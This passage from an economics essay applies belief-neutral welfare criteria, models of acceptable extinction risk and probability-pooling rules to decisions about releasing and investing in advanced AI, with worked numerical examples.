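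But the labs would not have to agree on an exact figure. The precaution costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, so the rule is worthwhile under any belief that puts the average failure rate above 5%. If four labs expected one system in five to fail and the fifth lab expected one in ten, the rule would still be worthwhile under every lab's belief. But if one lab put the average at 1%, it would expect a total loss of 5 without the rule and a cost of 25 with it, so the planner could no longer rank the two options. The labs must also agree that the precaution works. If they expect one system in five to fail but the precaution prevents less than a quarter of those failures, the rule costs more than it saves.

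The model also depends on the labs' risks being independent. If misalignment came from training methods that all five shared, their systems would tend to succeed or fail together. A lab confident in its own system would then have good reason to be confident in the others, and would no longer accept that one of the five was going to fail. The seat-belt argument is therefore more convincing for failures that depend on a particular lab's carelessness, such as poor security or rushed testing, than for failures caused by a flaw in the whole industry's methods.

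### When share prices drive investment

Investors who agree about a company's prospects can still push it to invest too much because they expect to disagree later. In a third model, two investors own a firm that is deciding how much capacity to build. Nobody can bet against the shares by selling borrowed ones, which is called short selling. The return on each unit of capacity depends on two pieces of news and falls as the firm builds more.

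Both investors think the first piece of news is equally likely to be good or bad. Investor B thinks the same of the second piece regardless of the first, but investor A overreacts. A puts the chance that the second piece is good at 0.5 + δ if the first was good and at 0.5 − δ if it was bad. A will therefore value the shares more than B does after good news, and less after bad news. Anyone who owns a share today can hope to sell it tomorrow to whichever investor then values it more.

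If the firm builds n units, both investors expect a share to return R − n in the end, where R is a constant. But both will pay R − n + δ/2 for it because they hope to resell it. A firm that maximizes its market value will therefore build R/2 + δ/4 units, which is more than the R/2 units that maximize the total expected return, n × (R − n).

For example, if R is 2 and δ is 0.4, the best capacity is 1, but the firm builds 1.1. Its shares trade at 1.10, although both investors expect them to return only 0.90. The total expected return falls from 1 to 0.99 under every weighted average of their beliefs, so the extra investment is belief-neutral inefficient. Both investors know the firm is building too much, and each expects to pass the loss on to the other. The high share price does no harm in itself, because it only moves money between buyers and sellers.

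Here 10% too much capacity wastes only 1% of the return, so the model is better evidence that such waste exists than that it is large. Brunnermeier and colleagues also cite a 2005 study that found firms tend to invest more when analysts' forecasts are further apart.

AI investment would fit this model if companies were building data centers because their share prices were high, if those prices were high because owners hoped to resell to more optimistic buyers, and if pessimists could not lower the prices by selling short. The last condition is least plausible for the large listed technology companies, whose shares are easy to short. It is most plausible for labs whose shares do not yet trade publicly, such as Anthropic, which was still preparing to sell stock to the public in mid-November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026).

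The evidence that share prices are driving the spending is also weak. *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?*, from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, calls it plausible that technology companies have high share prices despite investors' doubts about their AI spending. If so, a company that spent less might be worth more. CEIBS's updated version, *AI Bubble*, adds that in October 2026 the S&P 500 index of large American companies traded at 19.0 times expected earnings, slightly below its five-year average of 19.8. That doesn't fit well with a bubble in the whole market, but an index can hide a bubble in a few companies, and it leaves out unlisted labs.

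Speculation can even be useful by the belief-neutral criterion. Suppose a company needs $4.9 million for a project that will return the money plus a gain of $4.8 million (the numbers are invented, but the model comes from Brunnermeier and colleagues). To raise the money, it has to sell an asset whose expected value, known only to the company, could be anything from nothing to $10 million. Buyers suspect that a company eager to sell has a bad asset, so they offer at most $4.8 million, which is too little to fund the project. But if some optimistic buyers think the asset could be worth up to $11 million, they will offer $5.5 million. The company then sells even the best asset, because $5.5 million plus the gain of $4.8 million is more than $10 million. The buyers may have overpaid, but that only transfers money to the company, and everyone agrees that the project is worth having.

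Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, gives a reason why overpriced AI shares in particular might do lasting good. In his model, AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it. Their savings eventually lower interest rates enough to sustain a much larger stock of data centers and other capital. The economy would never reach that point with correctly priced shares, but it can with a temporary bubble if companies build enough before it bursts. Wages rise along the way, even though workers' share of income falls, and investors who overpaid bear the losses. If the bubble bursts too early, the economy falls back to where it began.

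Investors in Caballero's model are all too optimistic, while those in Brunnermeier and colleagues' model speculate on each other's future opinions, so both models can be right about different booms. Neither includes misalignment. If building faster made a catastrophe more likely, anyone who took the danger seriously would count that as a further harm from overinvestment. But someone who expected the extra capacity to bring large benefits to people outside the market, such as new medicines, could reasonably conclude that companies were building too little. The planner would then face the same problem as in the release example.

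### Where the two tests conflict

The pillow bet fails the no-betting test because no shared belief would make both Joe and Bob want it. But the test doesn't rank leaving the pillow alone above the bet, because both men prefer to bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues can call the bet inferior because they disregard preferences based on beliefs that may be distorted.

They do not rule out every bet. In the previous section, the public paid the lab 1 if its system was aligned, and the lab paid the public 10 if it was not. If neither side minds risk, this contract leaves their combined total unchanged in both states, so it is neither better nor worse than no contract. If a lawyer charged a fee to draw up the contract, or if both sides faced no risk beforehand and were even slightly averse to it, the contract would be worse than no contract under every belief in the set.

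The tests also give different results for the release that the lab made acceptable by promising to pay the public 85 if the system turned out to be misaligned. That deal passes the no-betting test. Under the belief-neutral criterion, the payments cancel out and release is still worth anything from +7.8 to −12, so the planner reaches no verdict. The belief-neutral result seems better, because the promise to pay does not make the system safer.

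Sometimes one test favors a trade and the other counts against it. Gilboa and colleagues describe a choice facing Amy and Bruce, with the following gains and losses from a trade:

| State | Amy's probability | Bruce's probability | Change for Amy | Change for Bruce | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.375 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

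Amy expects to gain 0.1 and Bruce expects to gain 0.025. Both would also expect to gain if they shared the probabilities 0.325, 0.375 and 0.300, so the trade passes the no-betting test. But their expected total gain is positive only if state 2 is more likely than state 3. Amy thinks the two states are equally likely and Bruce thinks state 3 is more likely, so the expected total gain is 0 under Amy's beliefs and −0.05 under Bruce's. With equal weights on the two people, the trade is belief-neutral inferior.

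Gilboa and colleagues use this case to defend their wider range of beliefs, since the truth need not lie between Amy's belief and Bruce's. But a planner who considers only beliefs that lie between people's own cannot be persuaded by a promise of "eternal bliss" that every trader considers impossible. That advantage seems worth having for AI, although the planner must then know what people really believe and, under Definition 1, must also decide how much each person's well-being counts.

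### The charge of paternalism

A planner who overrules a bet that two adults want to make treats them as unable to look after themselves. Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, asks what justifies this if both investors know they are trading only because they disagree and nobody else is harmed. He does not accept that beliefs deserve less respect than tastes. Part of his argument is the mathematical point that someone who thinks rain is more likely than other people do can behave exactly like someone who shares the common forecast but values money more when it rains. Regulators who see only the choices cannot tell the two apart, so an investor accused of speculating could always claim to be insuring against something.

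Brunnermeier and colleagues concede that their criterion is paternalistic but call it a "collective" paternalism. It applies only to the combined effect of what several people with conflicting beliefs do. Suppose someone puts most of their savings into one company's shares. Even if an onlooker thinks this foolish, the investor's own belief belongs to the reasonable set and supports the choice, so a planner cannot use the criterion to judge it. This is a real limit, but it may not satisfy everyone, because a seat-belt law still overrides each person's judgment about their own safety, even if each of them would support the same law for everybody else.

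The planner also needs evidence that beliefs are distorted. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of people who invest heavily in their own employer or industry and tend to lose money on it. These investors can't be insuring themselves, because their wages already depend on the same companies. They probably aren't using inside knowledge either, because then they should make money on average. Distorted beliefs are the most plausible remaining explanation.

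Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, raise a different problem. They prove that a regulator who blocks any trade that all the traders want must break at least one of three rules:

1. Approve every trade among people who share the same beliefs.
2. If several separate trades of this kind are acceptable, approve them together.
3. If two unrelated trades are acceptable together, approve either one alone.

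The proof can start from Ann and Bill's bet on the price of oil. Cai shares Ann's belief and will have $2 if oil is expensive but only 10 cents if it is cheap. Djal shares Bill's belief and is in the opposite position. Ann trades with Cai, and Bill trades with Djal, so that Cai and Djal are protected at either price. The first rule requires the regulator to approve both trades, and the second requires it to approve the combination. But everyone ends up with the same amount as if Ann had traded with Bill, and Cai with Djal. The third rule then requires the regulator to approve Ann's trade with Bill alone, which is the original bet.

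A planner who follows Brunnermeier and colleagues breaks the second and third rules, but it is doubtful that the second is worth keeping. Crès and Tvede themselves construct two trades that a planner would approve separately. Across four states, the first changes total well-being by +1, +1, −2 and −2, and the second by −2, −2, +1 and +1. Each pair of traders thinks the two states where its trade raises the total are more than twice as likely as the other two. But together the trades lower the total by 1 in every state. A regulator who saw both trades would have good reason to object, even though the traders within each pair agree about the odds.

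Crès and Tvede reply that people with opposite beliefs live side by side all the time. They imagine two people offered a pill that will either save them both or kill them both. One wants to take it and the other refuses, so a regulator who hears from both knows that one of them will die. But some people are religious and others are not, and no single probability that God exists would justify both ways of life. If a regulator could intervene whenever people's choices had no common justification, it could intervene in almost anything.

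This is a good argument for letting people make their own decisions where they can. It is weaker for the release of an AI system, because the lab's decision exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused. Duffie sets harm to third parties aside but agrees that it matters for policy. The charge of paternalism therefore applies to a ban on private bets about AI, or to a safety rule for a lab that endangers only itself, but hardly to stopping a release that the people at risk oppose.

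The premise that some beliefs are distorted causes more difficulty. Brunnermeier and colleagues focus on errors in handling evidence and set aside differences in priors. A planner cannot infer such errors just from the lab saying 2% and the public saying 20%. When everyone wants a deal, only this premise entitles the planner to overrule them. In a dispute over a release, the planner has to disappoint one side either way. If the lab put the chance of misalignment at 10% and the public put it at 20%, the planner could oppose the release without accusing either of faulty reasoning.

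## How much risk of catastrophe the benefits of AI could justify

The belief-neutral criterion does not settle the release example, because the cutoff of 9.1% lies between the lab's 2% and the public's 20%. But that cutoff depends on invented stakes, and with different stakes the two sides could agree on the decision while still disagreeing about the odds. If an aligned system were worth 30 instead of 10, the cutoff would be 30/130, or about 23%, and both sides would want the release. If it were worth only 1, the cutoff would be about 1%, and both would want to hold back.

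Several researchers have tried to calculate the highest risk of catastrophe that the benefits of advanced AI as a whole could justify. Their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%, mostly because they make different assumptions about what is valuable.

### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a technology that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year forever but might kill everyone at the moment of adoption. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being if γ is 1, but if γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last and well-being approaches a ceiling.

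Let c be consumption, with today's level equal to 1, and let being dead count as 0. A year of life is then worth

6 + ln c if γ = 1

7 − 1/c if γ = 2

6.5 − 1/(2c²) if γ = 3

In every case, Jones picks the constants so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. This fits common American estimates of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year of consumption.

| Consumption compared with today | Value of a year, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
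|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| Ten times as much | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

To find the cutoff, add up the value of all future years with and without AI. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, half for impatience and half for the ordinary risk of dying. At that rate, a constant amount every year adds up to the amount divided by 0.02. An amount that also shrinks by a rate g adds up to the amount divided by 0.02 + g. When γ is 2, the term 1/c shrinks as fast as consumption grows, so the totals are

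without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

with AI, if everyone survives: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

If the probability of extinction is δ, AI is worth adopting when (1 − δ) × 341.7, the expected value of the future with AI, is more than 325, the value without it. This requires δ to be below 4.9%. The threshold is low because five times as much growth makes the future only about 5% better, since most of its value comes from being alive at all.

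The same steps give totals of 316.7 and 322.7 when γ is 3, for a cutoff of 1.9%. When γ is 1, the totals are 350 and 550, and the cutoff is 36%. Even if AI made consumption unlimited overnight, the cutoff would be only 7.1% when γ is 2 and 2.6% when γ is 3. When γ is 1, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

In a simpler model, Jones lets society choose how long to run the AI, with each year of use bringing 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. If γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. But if the annual risk is 2%, society should not start at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. So someone who puts the annual risk at 1% and someone who puts it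 at 2% may disagree completely about policy if γ is 1, and hardly at all if γ is 3.

### Why some cutoffs are close to zero

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find far lower cutoffs for an AI that takes over and, if misaligned, kills everyone immediately. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and curvature of 1.5, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.28%, according to their table and formulas. Their text gives about 0.0028%, which appears to be a slip, since the table lists 0.0028 as a probability, not a percentage. The cutoff is 45% with curvature of 1 and about 0.001% with curvature of 2.

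The drop from 45% to 0.001% is much steeper than in Jones's model because Growiec and Prettner do not use the observed value of life to set their scale for well-being. In their model, well-being is zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With curvature of 2, a year of life is then already worth 1 − 1/47,000 out of a possible 1, so AI can add almost nothing. The same formula implies that people would give up 47,000 years' worth of consumption for one more year of life. With curvature of 1.5, the figure is about 430 years' worth, or $17 million at Jones's level of consumption. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much, so Jones's cutoffs are more credible.

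Jones's preferred values of γ are also open to challenge. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that γ can be estimated from how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. Studies find that a 10% rise in income raises the value of life by 5% to 10%, which implies a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. With any γ in that range, permanent growth of 10% a year would have infinite value in Jones's model and would justify any risk short of certainty. This is partly a reason to doubt that such growth could last forever. But Growiec and Prettner cite other studies, of how people save and take risks, that mostly put γ above 1. They also warn that nobody knows whether estimates from such choices are any guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

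### Longer lives, later generations and recoverable losses

Medical progress raises Jones's cutoff more than any amount of wealth does when γ is 2 or 3, because additional years of life don't lose value in the model the way additional consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ at 3.

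Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning furthest. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares the decision to a heart patient's choice about risky surgery: everyone alive today will die anyway without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that could stop aging would give them 1,400. Adopting it then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

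where x is the risk that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. Discounting matters a great deal here, because most of the extra years are far away. At 3% a year, Bostrom's assumptions imply a cutoff of about 44% instead of 97%.

These figures count only people alive now, and Bostrom says a full assessment would have to include other things. Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Correct life-expectancy figures would not refute his point about consent, since even a surgeon who is right about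 the odds needs the patient's permission.

Caring more about future generations usually lowers the cutoff, because extinction then destroys more. When Jones discounts the future less, the cutoff for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because in this model every later generation would live longer too and the population would be permanently larger. Someone who wants humanity to continue, but doesn't think longer lives for some people can make up for the end of everyone, would reject this result. Jones also concedes that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many people feel that extinction is worse.

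The cutoff also rises sharply if people can survive the catastrophe. Suppose a failure halves consumption at once instead of killing everyone, and growth then continues at 2%. With γ at 2, the total value of the future falls from 325 to 300. Success is still worth 16.7 more than no AI, so the cutoff is 16.7/(16.7 + 25), or 40%, compared with 4.9% for extinction.

But people could survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. Lashkari asks about catastrophes in which people live on but a few hold all economic and political power, or in which nobody can find fulfillment through work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the related criticism that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. Someone who considers permanent rule by AI nearly as bad as extinction should use a cutoff close to the one for extinction, even if everyone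 would be rich under it.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Society can also pay to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much this is worth, assuming that AI is coming. Its main case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. It also assumes that safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending equal to a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. An average American's remaining life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

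Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those in which the risk was very small or hard to reduce. These estimates leave out future generations. Including one as large as the present generation raises the main estimate from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

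People with different odds may find it easier to agree on spending than on a release, because spending can vary by degrees. In the main case, someone who puts the risk at 0.5% would spend 8.3% of GDP and someone who puts it at 2% would spend 23.2%, so both would spend a lot. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would spend nothing.

The weakest assumption is that money can buy this much safety. Lashkari notes that all investment in AI was about 1% of US GDP, so 8% would be a very large sum for a field that may not have enough useful projects or trained people. The case for increasing spending is much stronger than the case for any particular percentage.

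### Waiting for a safer system

Most of these cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. A lab can usually wait, which can be better than either. Suppose that in the release example a delay would halve the probability of misalignment and reduce the benefit by a tenth. The lab would then expect 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.91 from a later release, slightly more than the 7.8 it expects from releasing now. The public would expect −1.9 instead of −12. Both therefore prefer the delay, even though the lab's 2% estimate is well below the cutoff of 9.1%. The public would still prefer no release at all.

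How long to wait depends on how fast safety improves. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at 2.6 years, without discounting, if the risk starts at 20% and halves every year. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, because beyond that, more people would die of ordinary causes during the wait than the added safety would save.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Based on one forecasting group's judgments, full speed carries a 75% risk of losing control. If the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original pace but up to a year behind schedule, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have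 received over five years. This assumes safety research is productive enough to reduce the risk this much, which nobody has measured. An 8% risk still exceeds Jones's cutoffs when γ is 2 or 3, unless AI also lengthens lives.

### If a rival would release anyway

Fear of a more dangerous rival can lead a lab to release a system it would otherwise hold back. Whether this fear justifies the release depends on how much the release would change the total risk. Suppose the lab's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 15% chance.

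| What the lab's release does | Total risk if the lab holds back | Total risk if it releases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rival's system off the market | 15% | 2% | −13 points |
| Adds a second, independent danger | 15% | 16.7% | +1.7 points |
| Adds a system that fails only if the rival's does | 15% | 15% | None |

The argument is strong in the first and third cases. In the second, the rival's system barely reduces the danger the lab adds, but it may greatly reduce the benefit the lab adds. If the rival already provides the 10 units of benefit and the lab would add only 1 more, the lab's cutoff falls to 1/111, or 0.9%. A lab that believes its own estimate of 2% should then hold back, because the rival's system has lowered the cutoff below that estimate.

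According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers now assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds over some baseline, but they choose different baselines. The approach is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. For example, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a freely downloadable model adds little danger if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. The approach is harder to apply to misalignment, since a new system might have goals that no existing system has.

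In February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety policy partly for this reason. It had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety (see GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the policy had always allowed revision if competitors did not make similar commitments. A critic replied under the post that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

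One objection is that every lab can make this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Suppose five labs each release a system with an independent 2% risk. Each can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points to a danger the others have already created. Together they create a 9.6% risk, above the 9.1% cutoff. If the first system brings the whole benefit of 10 and the others add nothing, one release is worth 7.8 and all five together are worth −0.6. Every lab can be right about its own share without anyone having decided that the total is acceptable.

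The reply shows that a lab cannot defend the overall level of risk by pointing to its rivals, and that a lab which sincerely makes that argument should welcome a limit that binds all labs. It leaves open whether a lab acting alone should always hold back.

### When a dispute about odds is about values

Suppose now that the lab's 2% and the public's 20% are estimates of the chance that AI as a whole will cause extinction. Under Jones's assumptions about growth, without longer lives, the belief-neutral criterion gives a different verdict for each value of γ:

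| γ | Cutoff | Lab, at 2% | Public, at 20% | Belief-neutral verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 2 | 4.9% | Adopt | Don't adopt | None |
| 3 | 1.9% | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

In every row, the planner is neutral about beliefs but must still decide how much extra wealth is worth. The criterion doesn't settle this, because it takes each person's well-being as given. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can also disagree about adopting AI if γ is 1 for one and 2 for the other.

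This may explain why some people who are alarmed about AI continue to build it. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" is well above 4.9% but below the 29% that Jones finds when AI also doubles life expectancy. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and company heads who will make the decision are unusually willing to risk extinction, or feel that competition forces them to. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity.

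Other published estimates also fall on both sides of Jones's cutoffs. The median LEAP expert's estimate of 2% for 2050 is just above the 1.9% cutoff and below the 4.9% one, though it is for the death of a tenth of humanity, not extinction. The median skeptic's estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 debate is below all of Jones's cutoffs but about a hundred times Growiec and Prettner's lowest cutoff. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% for extinction would rule out adoption in most of these models, but not in Bostrom's undiscounted calculation with a gain of 1,360 years.

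Survey researchers usually ask people how likely a catastrophe is. They could also ask what benefits people expect from advanced AI and the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept in return. If developers and the public would both accept a risk of up to 5%, their dispute would be about the odds. If developers would accept up to 30% and the public only 1%, they would still disagree about whether to proceed even if they agreed that the risk was 10%.

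## Whose probabilities count, and whether to merge them

Even if the lab and the public agree on the stakes, so that the cutoff stays at 9.1%, a regulator must still decide whose probabilities of misalignment to count. The range in the release example runs from 2% to 20% because those are the two parties' estimates. Adding a third party with an estimate of 40% would widen the range, and ignoring the public would leave only the lab's estimate. The regulator must also decide whether to merge the estimates into one probability, which economists call pooling. Either decision can determine whether the system is released.

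### Which beliefs to admit

Brunnermeier and colleagues allow every weighted average of the beliefs people actually hold. This keeps the regulator's opinions out of the decision, but it assumes that the truth lies between the parties' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reject that assumption, as the case of Amy and Bruce showed, and allow any belief. People still have to agree on the list of possible states, but Gilboa and colleagues expect that to be easier than agreeing on probabilities.

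Admitting beliefs this freely suits their test, which needs only one belief that would justify a trade, but it would make a rule that requires the same verdict under every belief unworkable. If a regulator admitted every probability of misalignment from 0% to 100%, the value of the release could be anywhere from +10 to −100, so the rule would reach no verdict. The same would happen with any system that could do both good and harm.

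Evidence can narrow the set of probabilities. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) suggests keeping the models that a statistician could not easily tell apart with limited data. The paper is about financial regulation, but the idea also applies to AI. Suppose labs have already released 20 comparable systems and all were aligned. If each had had a 20% chance of misalignment, the probability of such a clean record would have been about 1% (0.8 to the twentieth power). A regulator who rejects any estimate under which this record had less than a 5% chance would reject 20% but keep everything up to about 14%. That range still includes the 9.1% cutoff, and the regulator could exclude every probability above the cutoff only after 32 clean releases. This calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones and that any misalignment in those would have been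 discovered by now, and people who fear misalignment often doubt both assumptions.

A regulator could instead count only the estimates of people who have forecast other events well. A good record is hard to fake, but it may not separate the two sides. A pessimist who expects danger only from much more capable systems predicts the same quiet few years as an optimist, so both may score equally well. Skilled forecasters may also disagree with experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2%, and experts put it at 12%. If these were estimates for the release, a regulator who trusted the superforecasters would approve it, but one who trusted the experts would not.

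The last option is to count only the probabilities of people who have seen the lab's tests. In the release example, that leaves only the lab's 2% estimate, so the system is released. Most people who know a system well work for the company that wants to sell it, so this rule would be more attractive if independent evaluators had the same access.

### How unanimity rewards exaggeration

If a verdict needs the support of every admitted belief, one person can block it, and people have a reason to misstate what they believe. For example, the lab puts the probability of misalignment at 10% and the public puts it at 20%, but the lab expects to gain from a release because it counts only a tenth of the loss. The planner can oppose the release if the lab reports its belief honestly. But by reporting 5%, the lab can prevent the beliefs from all supporting that verdict, and the planner then does not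 intervene.

A regulator could reverse the default and forbid a release if it would be unjustified under any one of the probability estimates the regulator accepts. Opponents of the release would then be the ones tempted to misreport their beliefs. Someone who believes the chance of misalignment is 5%, but dislikes the system for other reasons, could block it by claiming 15%.

Ignoring the highest and lowest few percent of estimates would stop one person from swaying the merged estimate by exaggerating, but it could also exclude the estimate of the one engineer who has noticed a serious flaw. Rewarding people for accuracy works well when the outcome will eventually be known, but if the regulator holds a system back, nobody may ever learn whether it was misaligned.

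### Why no rule can respect everyone's judgment

Merging the estimates would avoid deadlock, and economists have a well-known model for merging values. In 1955 John Harsanyi considered a society whose members all maximize expected utility using the same probabilities. He showed that if the society also maximizes expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

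It would be natural to extend this to people with different probabilities, but it cannot be done without giving something up. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an early version of this result in 1979, and Mongin proved another in 1995. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, consider it his most celebrated contribution to the subject. As Mongin explains it, the theorem combines two demands:

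1. Society must be as rational as its members, with one coherent set of probabilities and one set of values.
2. Society must respect the Pareto principle.

Suppose people differ in both probabilities and values. If society only has to follow preferences that everyone holds strictly, one person becomes a kind of dictator, whose probabilities or values society adopts. If society must also follow any preference that some people hold and nobody opposes, no rule meets both requirements.

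A two-person case shows why. Suppose the lab and the public are both risk-neutral and each cares only about its own wealth. By Harsanyi's argument, society values an outcome at *a* times the lab's wealth plus *b* times the public's. Assume both weights are positive, and let *p* be society's probability of misalignment.

First, suppose the lab can take a gamble that pays it 1 if the system is aligned and costs it 10 if not, without affecting the public's wealth. The lab puts the probability of misalignment at 2%, so it expects to gain 0.78. The lab wants the gamble and the public is indifferent, so society must approve. Society values the gamble at a × (1 − 11p), so p must be below 1/11.

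If the public is offered the same gamble and the lab's wealth is unaffected, the public, at 20%, expects to lose 1.2 and declines. The lab is indifferent, so society must decline too. Society values this gamble at b × (1 − 11p), which is negative only if p is above 1/11. This contradicts the first result.

Society could escape this by setting b to zero and adopting the lab's 2%, but then the lab is a dictator, and society ignores the public's objection to the second gamble. Letting society use a range of probabilities doesn't help, because the whole range would have to lie below 1/11 for one gamble and above it for the other. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues prove this in general in *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), for people who have exact but different probabilities and interests of their own.

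The two gambles also show what is wrong with the demands. If the lab takes the gamble and the public takes the opposite side, they have made the bet described in the section on trades, which both want only because they disagree about the odds. A society that follows the Pareto principle here has to endorse such bets. Most writers therefore give up the principle and keep the requirement that society be rational. Mongin notes that they still need to argue why a society should reason like a rational individual.

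### Averaging beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep a weaker Pareto principle. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and calling it off at 0, so each must think he has more than a 5/6 chance of winning. Their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense, so it gives society no reason to favor the duel.

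Their principle applies only to choices whose outcomes depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, such as a coin toss. If everyone is indifferent between two such choices, society must be too. This is enough to determine the form of society's probabilities as well as its values.

Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one half. Each person is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to show that society's probability for any event depends only on the probabilities that individuals give it. When two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their separate probabilities, for society as for each person. The only formula that fits is a weighted sum of the individuals'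 probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. (Further conditions ensure that no weight is negative.)

To judge the release, society must therefore pick one of the weighted averages that the belief-neutral planner considers. With equal weights, the probability of misalignment is 11% and the release is worth −2.1, so society should hold the system back. As before, society should release it if the public's weight falls below about 39%.

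The theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights for the lab and the public are one seemingly neutral choice, but counting every person equally would bring the average to almost 20%, because the public far outnumbers the lab's staff. The weaker principle also does not apply directly to the release, because people disagree about misalignment. The 11% follows only if society must have a single coherent probability for everything, including questions its members disagree about.

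Gilboa and colleagues see a political benefit in their result. If people's views could not be combined, a party with a narrow majority might feel excused from considering everyone else's.

### Two averages with opposite verdicts

Another common formula averages the logarithms of the odds. The lab's 2% means odds of 1 to 49 that the system is misaligned, and the public's 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Averaging the logarithms of two odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

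√(1/49 × 1/4) = 1/14

Odds of 1 to 14 are a probability of 1/15, or about 6.7%, which is below the cutoff.

| Formula, with equal weights | Probability of misalignment | Value of release | Verdict | Public's weight at which the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 11% | −2.1 | Hold back | 39% |
| Average of log-odds | 6.7% | +2.7 | Release | 63% |

The formulas differ because one measures disagreement in percentage points and the other in ratios of odds. In percentage points, the midpoint between the lab's 2% and the public's 20% is 11%. In ratios, the midpoint is odds of 1 to 14 (about 7%), because that is 3.5 times the lab's odds of 1 to 49, and the public's odds of 1 to 4 are 3.5 times higher again.

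The ordinary average is right for a regulator who thinks that either the lab or the public has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to have it. For that regulator, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 2% and a 50% chance that it is 20%, so the overall risk is 11%.

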